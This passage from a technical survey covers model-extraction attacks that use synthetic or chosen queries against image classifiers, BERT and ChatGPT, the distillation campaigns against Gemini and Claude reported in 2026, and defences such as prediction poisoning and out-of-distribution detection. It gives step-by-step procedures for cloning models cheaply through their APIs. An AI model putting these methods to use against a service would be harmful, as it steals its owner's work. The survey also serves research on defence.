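| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet-34) | 2 million | 27.95% | 4.93% | 11.87% | 15.36% |

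The rerun may understate IDEAL's accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues removed the altered images, but an attacker could keep them without extra queries by assuming that the victim would give a mirror image the same label as the original. Ordinary training reuses labels for altered copies in this way, and these copies help most on harder images. The rerun also used a single run per victim, and some victims were different. Zhang and colleagues list an accuracy of 89.45% for their CIFAR-100 victim, compared with 77.52% in the rerun. These differences could explain part of the fall on CIFAR-10 from 68.82% to 20.40%, but the published figure is no longer good evidence that 250,000 queries are enough.

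None of the three attacks did well on CIFAR-10 with that budget. For comparison, Truong and colleagues' clone reached 93.5% when they queried a similar victim with 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-100. Soft labels helped them, but the gap is so large that a small budget evidently makes real images much more useful.

### CaBaGE: choosing and reusing images more carefully

CaBaGE keeps DisGUIDE's two clones and its generator loss, and makes three changes:

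- **Several generators.** Eight generators each make an eighth of every batch. They share the class-balance loss, so one can compensate for classes that another neglects. The total number of images stays the same, so this takes hardly any more time.
- **Selective querying.** The generators make 1,000 images, and the attacker sends only 250 to the victim. These are the images with the greatest disagreement within each class, in equal numbers per class as judged by the clones. If a class has too few images, half of the missing places go to the remaining images with the most disagreement and half to images picked at random.
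- **Class-balanced replay.** The attacker stores old images separately for each class and draws equally from all classes. When a class's store is full, images that the clones already match well are the likeliest to make way for new ones.

CaBaGE also replays twelve batches of stored images per round, while DisGUIDE replays three. This gives CaBaGE's clones more training from each reply, so Rosenthal and colleagues raised DisGUIDE to twelve batches before testing the three changes. They added the changes one at a time on 17 combinations of dataset and victim, with small budgets and hard labels. The new replay method raised average accuracy in 11 of the 17 tests, and adding more generators then raised it in 14. Selective querying raised it in eight and lowered it in nine. Rosenthal and colleagues say it mainly makes the results more stable. Its effect on accuracy may be small because the generators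 have already learned to produce disagreement.

Whether replay helped depended on the victim. For a simple network trained on MNIST, the new replay raised accuracy from 11.35%, about chance level, to 48.58%. For a VGG-16 victim trained on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 38.94% to 27.13%, and the additional generators raised it to 39.57%.

With larger budgets, CaBaGE's soft-label clone came close to the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-100, reaching 75.96% with 10 million queries against the victim's 77.52%. It needed only 2.43 million queries to match DisGUIDE's final accuracy. The clone's fidelity was 89.56%, so it disagreed with the victim on about one test image in ten even though the two were almost equally accurate. This disagreement would matter little to an attacker who only wants an accurate model, but it could matter to one who uses the clone to prepare further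 attacks on the victim. With hard labels, the clone reached 89.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million queries and 64.45% on CIFAR-100 with 10 million.

In the hard-label tests, CaBaGE started without the number of victim classes or a list of them, and it added an output to the clones whenever the victim returned a new label. It also reduced the weight of the class-balance loss as the number of known classes $K$ grew, using $\lambda = 4/(10 + K)$. This gives 0.2 at 10 classes and about 0.036 at 100, close to the values that DisGUIDE had fixed in advance. If the generators never produce a class, the attacker has no way to tell that it is missing.

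Beetham and colleagues tested this setting a year before Rosenthal and colleagues presented it as new. Dual Student's clone reached 74.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know the number of classes, and 78.72% when the attacker did. CIFAR-10's ten classes are fairly easy to discover, so this result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a service with thousands of labels, some of them rare.

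### Confidence and disagreement at equal budgets

IDEAL's rerun and DisGUIDE used the same victims and budgets, so their results allow a rough comparison of the two rules. DisGUIDE, which selects by disagreement, was more accurate in 11 of the 17 tests, and IDEAL, which selects by confidence, was more accurate in the other six. When DisGUIDE replayed twelve batches per round instead of three, it was more accurate in 15. Its weaker first result was therefore due more to too little training on stored replies than to a poor choice of images.

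The comparison favours disagreement, but other differences between the methods could have affected the result. DisGUIDE had a second clone and its own replay scheme, while IDEAL was run without its altered images. A better experiment would change only the generator's loss.

There is at least a good reason to expect this result when queries are scarce. As Pei and colleagues objected, a clone learns little from replies to images it already classifies easily. If two clones predict different classes for an image, the reply must correct at least one of them. But early in an attack, disagreement may be nearly meaningless, because two untrained clones disagree only due to their random weights. This could be why both rules did so badly on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries.

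Their own attack, from December 2024, combines the two rules within one clone. They argue that the ideal query is an image on which the victim and clone give different answers, and that a few such queries should be more useful than many ordinary ones. A single clone cannot locate these images directly, so the attack uses its variance penalty to bring images near the clone's own decision boundaries, where the victim may still agree with the clone.

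Another way to save queries is to start with a generator that already makes fairly natural images. *QUDA* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this. Nguyen and colleagues describe its method as pre-training a generative adversarial network on public data to provide a weak prior. Because of this public data, the attack is data-free, as the title of *QUDA* calls it, only in the looser sense of the term. Pre-training also adds naturalness to confidence and disagreement as a criterion for choosing queries.

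### Accuracy that rises and falls

Nguyen and colleagues reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and measured the clone's accuracy throughout the attack. Accuracy was 51.43% at 7.4 million queries and 74.10% at 8.8 million. An attacker whose query budget ran out at the wrong point could therefore end up with a much worse clone than one who stopped a little earlier or later.

They attribute the oscillation to the alternating training. Each update to the generator changes the images it makes, so the clones learn from a different distribution in each round and may lose accuracy on real images. Student networks in data-free distillation forget for the same reason. Replaying stored images reduces the problem, but most of them come from earlier versions of the generator and none are real.

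Without test images, an attacker cannot tell which version of the clone is best. Agreement with the victim on synthetic images is a poor substitute for test accuracy because the generator is trained to make images that are hard for the clones. A fall in agreement may therefore mean that the clones have got worse or that the generator has got better.

For this reason, Rosenthal and colleagues had reported final rather than peak accuracies for DisGUIDE, and they also measured the difference. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, the clones averaged 87.93% at the end and 88.94% at their peak. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 62.04% and 62.52%. An attacker who completes the planned attack thus loses little accuracy. DisGUIDE lowers the clones' learning rate after 40% and 80% of the budget, which probably reduces the oscillation towards the end. The risk is greater if the service cuts the attacker off halfway.

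Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, MetaDFME, tries to keep the generator's images more consistent. It borrows from meta-learning, which trains a model to serve as a good starting point for many tasks, so that a few further steps adapt it to any one of them. Here each round of the attack counts as a task, because the clones have changed since the last one. The generator's training has an inner and an outer part:

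1. Copy the generator's weights $\theta$.
2. Train the copy for two steps on DisGUIDE's kind of loss, disagreement between the clones plus class balance. Call its new weights $\hat\theta$.
3. Move the original generator part of the way towards the copy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\hat\theta - \theta)$.
4. Use the copy to make images, query the victim, train both clones on the replies and replay stored images. Then discard the copy.

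If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, for example, the original would move a tenth of the way. The original retains the changes that successive copies share, while changes that suit only one round largely cancel out. Each copy starts from the original and takes only two steps, so it cannot drift far. The update has the same form as the moving average that Do and colleagues used to steady a generator in distillation, but their fast generator continued from its own weights, whereas MetaDFME's fast copy restarts from the original every round.

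With 10 million hard-label queries, MetaDFME's clones reached 85.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.82% and 50.21% for DisGUIDE in the same tests. On MNIST, with 1.2 million queries, the gap was ten points, and on SVHN there was almost none. The next table shows the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 in each quarter of the attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the query budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
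|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
| Last quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |

The intervals are for the average accuracy, so they understate how much accuracy varies between measurements. The settings imply about 49 measurements per quarter, so an interval of ±0.80 means accuracy typically varied by nearly three points around the average, and ±0.25 means about one point. MetaDFME varies more than DisGUIDE in the first quarter but is clearly steadier after that.

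The table also suggests that the drop to 51.43% was a rare dip, since DisGUIDE averaged 73.40% in the third quarter, when the drop happened. Still, an attacker gets only one clone for the money and would not know that it came from such a dip.

DisGUIDE did worse in these tests than in its original paper, where it reached 87.93% on CIFAR-10 with fewer queries. Nguyen and colleagues point to the range of pixel values. They say Rosenthal and colleagues had scaled the victim's data to the same range as the generator's images, −1 to 1, which an attacker could rarely match, so they left the victim's data unscaled for all attacks. This condition is stricter than an attacker would face with many real services, since a service that accepts ordinary image files reveals the permitted range. Rosenthal and colleagues had tested the effect of a related kind of knowledge, knowing how the victim normalises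 its inputs, and found almost no difference.

It is also unclear how much of MetaDFME's higher accuracy comes from meta-learning. Its clone reached 81.00% on CIFAR-10 with one inner step instead of two, about the same as DisGUIDE, and 83.22% with five. DisGUIDE updates its generator once per round, so some of the gain may come from training the generator more. In the tests for CaBaGE, a second generator update per round raised hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.87 points without meta-learning. That is less than a third of MetaDFME's advantage on the same dataset, though the two experiments used different settings. A run of DisGUIDE with two generator updates would have separated the two effects, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report one.

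## 2023–2026: Pre-trained image generators and language models

Most of the attacks described so far train their own generator from random weights. At first the generator produces little more than noise, but the attacker still pays for the victim's replies to it. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) calls this the cold-start problem and attributes it to the victim's decision boundaries being undefined for noise. A classifier does answer every query, but its answers to noise teach the attacker little.

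Thesia and Suthar estimate the waste at thousands of queries. With DFME's published settings, one round of training takes 1,792 queries, so an attacker with 2,000 can update the generator only once. The slow start probably lasts much longer than a few thousand queries, which would hardly matter in a budget of 20 million. Even CaBaGE's clones had reached only 26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 250,000 hard-label queries, though the generator is probably not the only cause.

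An attacker can avoid part of the problem by using a generator that someone else has trained. Sanyal and colleagues used proxy images in DFMS-HL for a similar reason, since synthetic images far from the victim's training data can require many queries. Some later attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. They can then turn pure noise into a new picture, usually one that matches a written prompt. Stable Diffusion and several others are free to download.

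### Images made from class names

Ionescu and Hondru consider an attacker who knows the names of the victim's classes but can afford very few queries. For CIFAR-10 they generate 5,000 images per class with prompts such as "A photo of a dog", which takes no queries. The attack then repeats five steps, usually three times:

1. Run the images that the victim has not labelled through the clone, record the clone's internal features for each, and average them by class to find each class's centre.
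2. Draw the same number of images from each class, favouring those near a centre, and query the victim on them.
3. Train the clone on all the images that the victim has labelled so far.
4. Give every other image a pseudo-label, based on the five labelled images whose features are most similar. Discard the image if this label contradicts its prompt, which happens to about 2% of them.
5. Train the clone on both kinds of labelled image together.

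In step 2, an image whose features lie at distance $\Delta$ from the nearest centre has weight $\exp(-\Delta / 2\sigma^2)$, with $\sigma = 17$. In step 4, closer neighbours have larger weights. For example, if an image had only two neighbours, with soft labels of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and weights of 0.9 and 0.6, its pseudo-label would be the weighted average of those labels, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

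The attack thus favors typical images. Ionescu and Hondru reason that the victim is more likely to mislabel unusual ones. This selection method is closer to the confidence rule than to the disagreement rule, although it uses the clone's features instead of its probabilities. Pei and colleagues' objection to easy images is weaker when the attacker has only a few dozen queries and the clone has no good decision boundaries to refine.

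The table shows how often the clone agreed with a CIFAR-10 victim, averaged over five runs. The victim, an older convolutional network called AlexNet, returned soft labels. The clone was a half-size AlexNet pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Queries | Neither technique | Typical images | Pseudo-labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 20.7% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 40 | 27.7% | 29.9% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
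| 160 | 36.3% | 41.8% | 40.8% | 46.0% |
| 640 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 2,560 | 47.7% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| 10,240 | 55.5% | 56.0% | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| 40,960 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

With 40 queries, each technique adds only a point or two, but together they add 13. Pseudo-labels are answers copied from other images, so they probably work better when those images are typical of their class. From 2,560 queries on, combining the techniques brings no further benefit. The last row is weak evidence about either technique, because the attack sets aside 15% of its 50,000 images for validation and the victim labels nearly all the rest.

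Another experiment shows how much the clone learns from the diffusion model. Ionescu and Hondru trained a ResNet-18 clone without querying the victim, using the class name in each prompt as the label. With 4,096 images per class, it agreed with the victim on 52.68% of test images. The full attack reached 39.90% agreement with 40 queries and 54.08% with 640. They conclude that queries are necessary, because the attack did far better than the query-free clone when both used the same number of images. But generating images uses no queries, so an attacker limited to 40 queries would have done better to train on 4,096 images per class labeled by their prompts.

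Photographs also remain competitive. KnockoffNets, which took its queries from CIFAR-100, beat the attack at budgets between about 320 and 10,240 queries when the attack's synthetic images came from Stable Diffusion. It did worse than the attack when those images came from GLIDE, another diffusion model.

### DiMEx: searching for images that the victim finds ambiguous

DiMEx does not fix its images in advance. It searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion, the compressed form in which the model represents a picture before decoding it. A point $z$ in this space has $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ coordinates. The search looks for the point whose image gives the victim's output the highest entropy:

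$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; H\big(V(G(z))\big)$$

Here $G$ is the frozen diffusion model. Since 16,384 coordinates are too many to search directly, DiMEx works with a much shorter vector $\theta$ and converts it with a fixed random matrix $A$:

1. Choose a vector $\theta$ and compute $z = A\theta$.
2. Make a cloud of slightly altered copies of $z$, decode them into images, query the victim and store the replies.
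3. Record the entropy of the victim's output at $z$.
4. Update a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the entropy at untried points and how uncertain each prediction is. Use it to choose the next $\theta$, and return to step 1.

When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains the clone on everything stored. The attacker uses a cloud of points because a single point cannot show how the victim's output changes around a boundary.

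Like the earlier Black-Box Ripper, DiMEx searches a frozen generator, but it looks for images that the victim classifies with low confidence rather than high confidence. Neither search uses the clone, so neither chooses queries by disagreement, and DiMEx can keep returning to a region even when the stored replies already contain enough information about it.

Thesia and Suthar attacked ResNet-34 victims with ResNet-18 clones. The table shows the clones' agreement with their victims when the victims returned only the top label. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

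| Dataset | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | KnockoffNets, 2,000 | DFME, 2,000 | DiMEx, 100,000 | KnockoffNets, 100,000 | DFME, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 92.4% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 35.4% | 25.1% | 83.1% | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| GTSRB | 55.4% | 42.1% | 38.2% | 96.1% | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 12.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 59.4% | 55.0% | 40.0% |

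DiMEx leads on all five datasets at 2,000 queries, but by 100,000 queries one of the other attacks has overtaken it on four of them. Its early lead is much larger over DFME than over KnockoffNets, which sends real photographs and so has no cold start. This suggests that natural-looking images account for much of the gain. Thesia and Suthar do not report a test with random images from Stable Diffusion, which would have measured what the search adds.

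The search should be useless in the hard-label setting. A top label has no entropy, so every point would score zero and the Gaussian process would have no signal to guide the search. The paper does not explain how the attack avoids this problem. Its soft-label results offer some indirect evidence that the search helps when entropy can be measured. At 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10, soft labels raise DiMEx's agreement by 16.8 points, to 58.3%, and KnockoffNets' by only 5.8. On the other datasets, DiMEx gains about twice as much from soft labels as KnockoffNets does. Soft labels may just be more useful for ambiguous images, but that would also mean the search had found some.

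The figures for DFME are hard to reconcile with earlier work. Beetham and colleagues reported that DFME reached 68.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hard labels after 20 million queries. Here it reaches 85.2% agreement after 100,000 queries, which allow only about 56 generator updates at its published settings. Perhaps the clones started from ImageNet weights, as the victims did. If so, the table shows how fast a pre-trained clone learns, and the accuracies do not apply to attacks that start from scratch.

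### Whether a downloaded generator counts as data

Thesia and Suthar call DiMEx data-free because the attacker has no images resembling the victim's training set, but it is data-free only in the looser sense that allows a generator trained on real data. Stable Diffusion learned from a vast number of captioned pictures from the web, including dogs, cars and road signs. For everyday subjects, the attacker therefore has a good substitute for the victim's data without collecting any. In practice, the quality of that substitute depends on whether the generator's training pictures covered the victim's subject.

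Thesia and Suthar name medical and industrial imaging as fields where public photographs are of little help, but they tested their attack on house numbers, traffic signs and common objects. Ionescu and Hondru give a hint of what might happen in other fields. They compared generated images with real ones using the Fréchet Inception distance, which is based on the features that a standard network extracts from each set. A lower distance means a closer match. The distance was 30.58 for pictures of food and between 35.75 and 47.45 for CIFAR-10, but 173.53 for faces showing eight different expressions. The real faces are small grey photographs, which may explain part of the distance. Their attack still clearly outperformed the four rival methods on the faces, so generated images can be useful even when they match the real ones poorly.

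A generated image can be a useful query even if it does not match its prompt, because the clone learns from the victim's label. If a diffusion model is prompted for a scan of a diseased eye but produces a healthy one, the victim can still label it as healthy. But if none of the generated scans contain the signs the victim uses to recognise the disease, the victim will rarely return that label, and no method of choosing among the scans can compensate for the missing signs.

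The attacker may also not know what to ask the image generator for. *Stealix* (2025) criticises earlier diffusion-based attacks for relying on hand-written prompts, and describes an attack that evolves its prompts automatically, without knowing the class names. DiMEx does not mention prompts. Its example images for SVHN resemble digits from the first query, but it does not explain how a search without prompts would find digits so quickly.

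### Nonsense queries to BERT

Pre-training had already made text classifiers easy to copy. Google trained the language model BERT on a large body of text and released it in 2018. Companies adapt it to a task by training it a little further on labelled examples. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) attacked such models with clones that also started from BERT.

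They used two kinds of query, strings of random words and text from Wikipedia. For tasks with two inputs, they added a simple rule. To make a question about a passage, for instance, they picked random words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. The table gives accuracy, except for SQuAD, where it gives a score out of 100 for how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one.

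| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive (SST-2) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% |

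The BoolQ clone is weaker than it looks, since always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. Using fifty times as many queries raised the clone's accuracy to 72.7%, at a cost of $516. Hiding the victim's probabilities did little to prevent copying on any of the three tasks where the victim outputs them. The clones trained on Wikipedia text lost less than one point when they received only the top labels.

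Random words work so much better than random pixels partly because the clone has already been pre-trained on language. Krishna and colleagues also trained a smaller network without this pre-training. On SQuAD it scored 79.5 when trained on the victim's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 with queries from Wikipedia. Natural text, like natural images, also matters more when queries are scarce. With a tenth of the queries, the SST-2 clone reached 89.6% with Wikipedia text and 75.9% with random words.

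Choosing text queries near a decision boundary proved difficult because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Krishna and colleagues tried using gradients to decide which words to swap, with limited success.

They did find a way to tell good queries from bad ones, and it seems to contradict the disagreement rule. They trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random starting points, and gave them all the same nonsense questions. Clones learned considerably more from questions the five agreed on than from those they disagreed on. If five equally good models answer a question differently, the answer probably depends more on chance than on the task, so copying it teaches a clone little.

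An attacker has only one victim, so Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement between clones instead. But two clones may disagree about a question either because they have not yet learned the answer or because the question has no sensible answer. With nonsense text, a rule like DisGUIDE's could therefore use up the query budget on questions whose answers are arbitrary.

### Lion: more of what the student finds hard

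A chatbot poses a further difficulty because it returns text instead of scores for a fixed list of classes. A reply of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has around $10^{470}$ possible forms, so the attacker cannot list their probabilities to compute entropy or KL divergence. In *Lion*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) conclude that gradient estimation does not transfer well to such models, and that a generator of varied, sensible instructions is harder to build than an image generator.

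They therefore had the teacher do both jobs. The teacher was ChatGPT, and the student was LLaMA, an open language model from Meta with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They started from 52,000 instructions, which an earlier project had generated from 175 hand-picked ones, and ran three rounds:

1. Collect ChatGPT's replies to the current instructions and train the student on them.
2. Take every instruction used so far, show ChatGPT its own reply and the student's, and have it score both for quality. Do this twice with the order reversed, and average the scores.
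3. Call an instruction hard if ChatGPT's reply scores at least one point more than the student's. Have ChatGPT write 3,000 new instructions resembling hard ones and 3,000 resembling easy ones, and use these in the next round.

This is the disagreement game of Fang and colleagues, with a judge in place of the loss and a prompt in place of the generator's gradient. But the method looks only for instructions on which the student does worse than the teacher, which is narrower than disagreement. An instruction counts as easy if the two give opposite answers of equal quality, or if the student's answer is better. This suits someone who wants the teacher's ability more than its exact behaviour.

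Measuring the gap used most of the roughly 450,000 calls that Jiang and colleagues report. Judging every stored instruction twice in each round takes $2 \times (52{,}000 + 58{,}000 + 64{,}000) = 348{,}000$ calls. The student trained on only 70,000 replies. The whole process cost nearly $900.

They varied the mix of new instructions for the smaller student. AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard are collections of exam and reasoning questions. For the open-ended score, the stronger model GPT-4 rates the student's replies against ChatGPT's.

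| New instructions | Open-ended, relative to ChatGPT | AGIEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resembling hard ones | 89.60% | 24.3% | 30.8% |
| Two hard to one easy | 92.95% | 25.7% | 33.1% |
| Equal numbers | 93.81% | 26.3% | 32.0% |
| One hard to two easy | 91.77% | 23.9% | 29.6% |
| All resembling easy ones | 90.02% | 22.1% | 24.3% |

This is a cleaner test of the disagreement rule than most image experiments, because only the choice of queries changes. Hard instructions clearly help with reasoning, but a student trained only on them does worse than one trained on a mixture. Jiang and colleagues included easy instructions to prevent forgetting and keep the instructions varied. Image attacks use replay and the class-balance loss for the same purposes.

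The larger student achieved 98.38% of ChatGPT's score on the open-ended questions, but it did worse on the reasoning tests. It scored 34.2% on AGIEval, where ChatGPT scored 47.2%, and 36.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, where ChatGPT scored 48.9%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such students copy ChatGPT's style better than its reasoning. Their student still beat Vicuna, a comparable imitation of ChatGPT, on both reasoning tests.

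### Campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026

Companies now describe unauthorized distillation on a far larger scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model. The senders tried to obtain the model's full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Their prompts covered a wide range of tasks, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

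Later the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese laboratories. It counted over 150,000 from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 13 million from MiniMax. The exchanges focused on coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

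In June 2026, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September it named seven laboratories and described one operation of 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99%.

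The companies describe enormous numbers of prompts that set ordinary tasks. Anthropic gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights with complete reasoning, and says it would look harmless on its own. Neither Anthropic, in its February account, nor Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions queries chosen by confidence or disagreement. They might not be able to detect such choices, since a laboratory could compare Claude's replies with its own model's on its own computers and then send more prompts of the kind where its model did worse. Concentrating on the tasks at which Claude is strongest has a similar effect but does not require measuring individual prompts.

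Some uses of Claude also resemble the extra jobs that Lion gave to ChatGPT. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and that distillers may want it to produce tens of thousands of new training tasks. But these laboratories need invented queries less than the attacker in the image experiments did, because they run their own chatbots. ClawBeat reports that some of them fed their users' conversations into Claude.

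## 2018–2026: Defences against synthetic queries

The owner of a victim model can change its replies to customers but cannot choose their queries. Some defences distort the returned probabilities so that a clone learns the wrong things from them. Others distort only the replies to unfamiliar inputs, train the victim to resist copying, or look for signs of an attack in the queries.

### Distorted probabilities

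Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, keep the victim's top label and make the rest of the reply misleading. Their "reverse sigmoid" replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\hat p_i = \alpha\Big(p_i - \beta\big(\sigma(\gamma\,\sigma^{-1}(p_i)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength and shape of the distortion, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, and the victim gives cat, dog and lorry probabilities of 0.989, 0.010 and 0.001, the service returns about 0.60, 0.17 and 0.23. Cat is still the top label, but lorry now seems more probable than dog. The attacker cannot simply reverse the formula, because two different probabilities can lead to the same distorted value. With $K$ classes,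 this leaves up to $2^K$ possible sets of original probabilities for each image.

An attacker can always discard the probabilities and keep the label, so Lee and colleagues aimed only to distort the probabilities enough to make that the attacker's best option. On MNIST, a clone trained on undistorted probabilities reached 97% agreement with the victim using 300 real images, while a clone trained on top labels reached only 96% with 19,200. Gaps like this underlie their claim that the defence can force an attacker to use up to 64 times as many queries.

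Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, chose the distortion by its effect on the clone's training. Let $g$ be the gradient that the clone would compute from the true reply $V$, and $\tilde g$ the gradient from a distorted reply $\tilde V$. The defence looks for the reply that turns the gradient furthest from its true direction, within a budget $b$:

$$\max_{\tilde V}\; 2\big(1 - \cos\angle(\tilde g, g)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde V - V\|_1 \le b$$

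The service has no access to the clone, so it computes the gradients on a stand-in network. One with fixed random weights worked best. For each query, the service takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient that the stand-in would get from the true reply.
2. Try replies that put all the probability on a single class, and pick the one whose gradient deviates most.
3. Mix that reply into the true one as far as the budget allows.

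If the true reply is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the chosen class is lorry, and the budget is 0.5, the customer receives about (0.58, 0.07, 0.35). Cat still has the highest probability, but the clone learns that the image could well be a lorry.

Orekondy and colleagues tested their defence against four attacks that did not train a generator, including KnockoffNets and the augmentation method of Papernot and colleagues. Each attack used 50,000 queries. The defence lowered clone accuracy by 30–53% on MNIST and by 13–28% on a dataset of 200 bird species, while lowering the victim's own accuracy by 1–2%.

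Wang, Shen and colleagues later ran such a test in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (2023). They also included gradient redirection, a follow-up from *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) that uses a provably optimal algorithm to choose the distortion. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 clones under a budget of 1.0. DFME estimates gradients from soft labels, and DFMS-HL uses only top labels.

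| Attack and dataset | No defence | Random noise | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 87.36% | 84.28% | 78.06% | 79.33% |
| DFME, CIFAR-100 | 58.72% | 41.69% | 38.72% | 39.07% |
| DFMS-HL, CIFAR-10 | 84.67% | 84.02% | 84.06% | 84.28% |
| DFMS-HL, CIFAR-100 | 72.57% | 72.43% | 71.83% | 71.89% |

Against DFME on CIFAR-100, random noise accounts for 17 of the 20 points by which prediction poisoning lowers the clone's accuracy, so careful targeting adds little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stand-in network, which is very different from DFME's clone. The training loss may also matter, since prediction poisoning assumes that the clone trains with cross-entropy, while DFME uses the $\ell_1$ loss on recovered logits.

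None of the three defences makes a real difference against DFMS-HL. They distort the probabilities but leave nearly all the top labels unchanged, and DFMS-HL uses only the labels.

Honest users who need only the label also lose little. Prediction poisoning lowered the victim model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.91% to 94.58%. Users who rely on the probabilities lose much more, because a budget of 1.0 allows the service to move half of the total probability to the wrong classes. That would be hard to accept for someone who uses the probabilities to decide which medical images a doctor should check.

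### Different answers to unfamiliar inputs

A service that distorts every reply has to limit the distortion for the sake of its honest users. *D-ADD* points out that this also limits the protection. The service could distort replies far more if it did so only for attackers. One way to identify attackers is by their synthetic images, which usually look nothing like the victim's training data.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed a defence on this basis in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. A detector flags out-of-distribution queries, meaning those unlike the victim's training data, and the service mixes misleading predictions into its replies to them. Unlike the reverse sigmoid, this defence can change the top label, so it also affects hard-label attacks.

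The same two researchers and Prakash later proposed an ensemble of diverse models. The models agree on familiar images, which they were all trained to classify, but give conflicting outputs on unfamiliar ones. A clone trained on a mixture of these outputs therefore has no consistent function to copy. Wang and colleagues object that the service must store several models and that the method relies on advance knowledge of the attacker's queries.

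Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, use a vision transformer as the detector. They fine-tune it on the victim's training data and record the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of its internal features for each class $c$. For a query with features $e$, the detector computes the distance to the nearest class:

$$d = \min_c\; (e - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (e - \mu_c)$$

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for some features varying more than others. If $d$ exceeds a threshold, the service returns random scores with probability $p$ and the true reply otherwise. Gurve and colleagues recommend $p = 0.7$. The occasional true replies help honest users whose images the detector has misjudged.

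The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against two attacks, DFME and DisGUIDE. DisGUIDE generates images on which two clone models disagree. The last row of the table shows how much each defence worsens the service for honest users.

| | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME clone, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| DisGUIDE clone, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
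| DisGUIDE clone, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Victim on real test images | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Both defences make the clones nearly useless, even with hard labels. Adaptive misinformation damages them more, but it lowers the victim's accuracy by 18 points, which few services would accept. MisGUIDE lowers it by less than four points. The comparison covers only one setting of each defence, though, and a less aggressive setting of adaptive misinformation might have done as well as MisGUIDE for the same loss of accuracy.

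The table leaves out another drawback of MisGUIDE. Its detector is a large network, pre-trained on millions of images, that classifies CIFAR-10 with 98.10% accuracy after fine-tuning. The service therefore has to run a better classifier than the victim on every query to protect the victim. An owner with such a network might prefer to sell access to it instead, and it would then need protection too.

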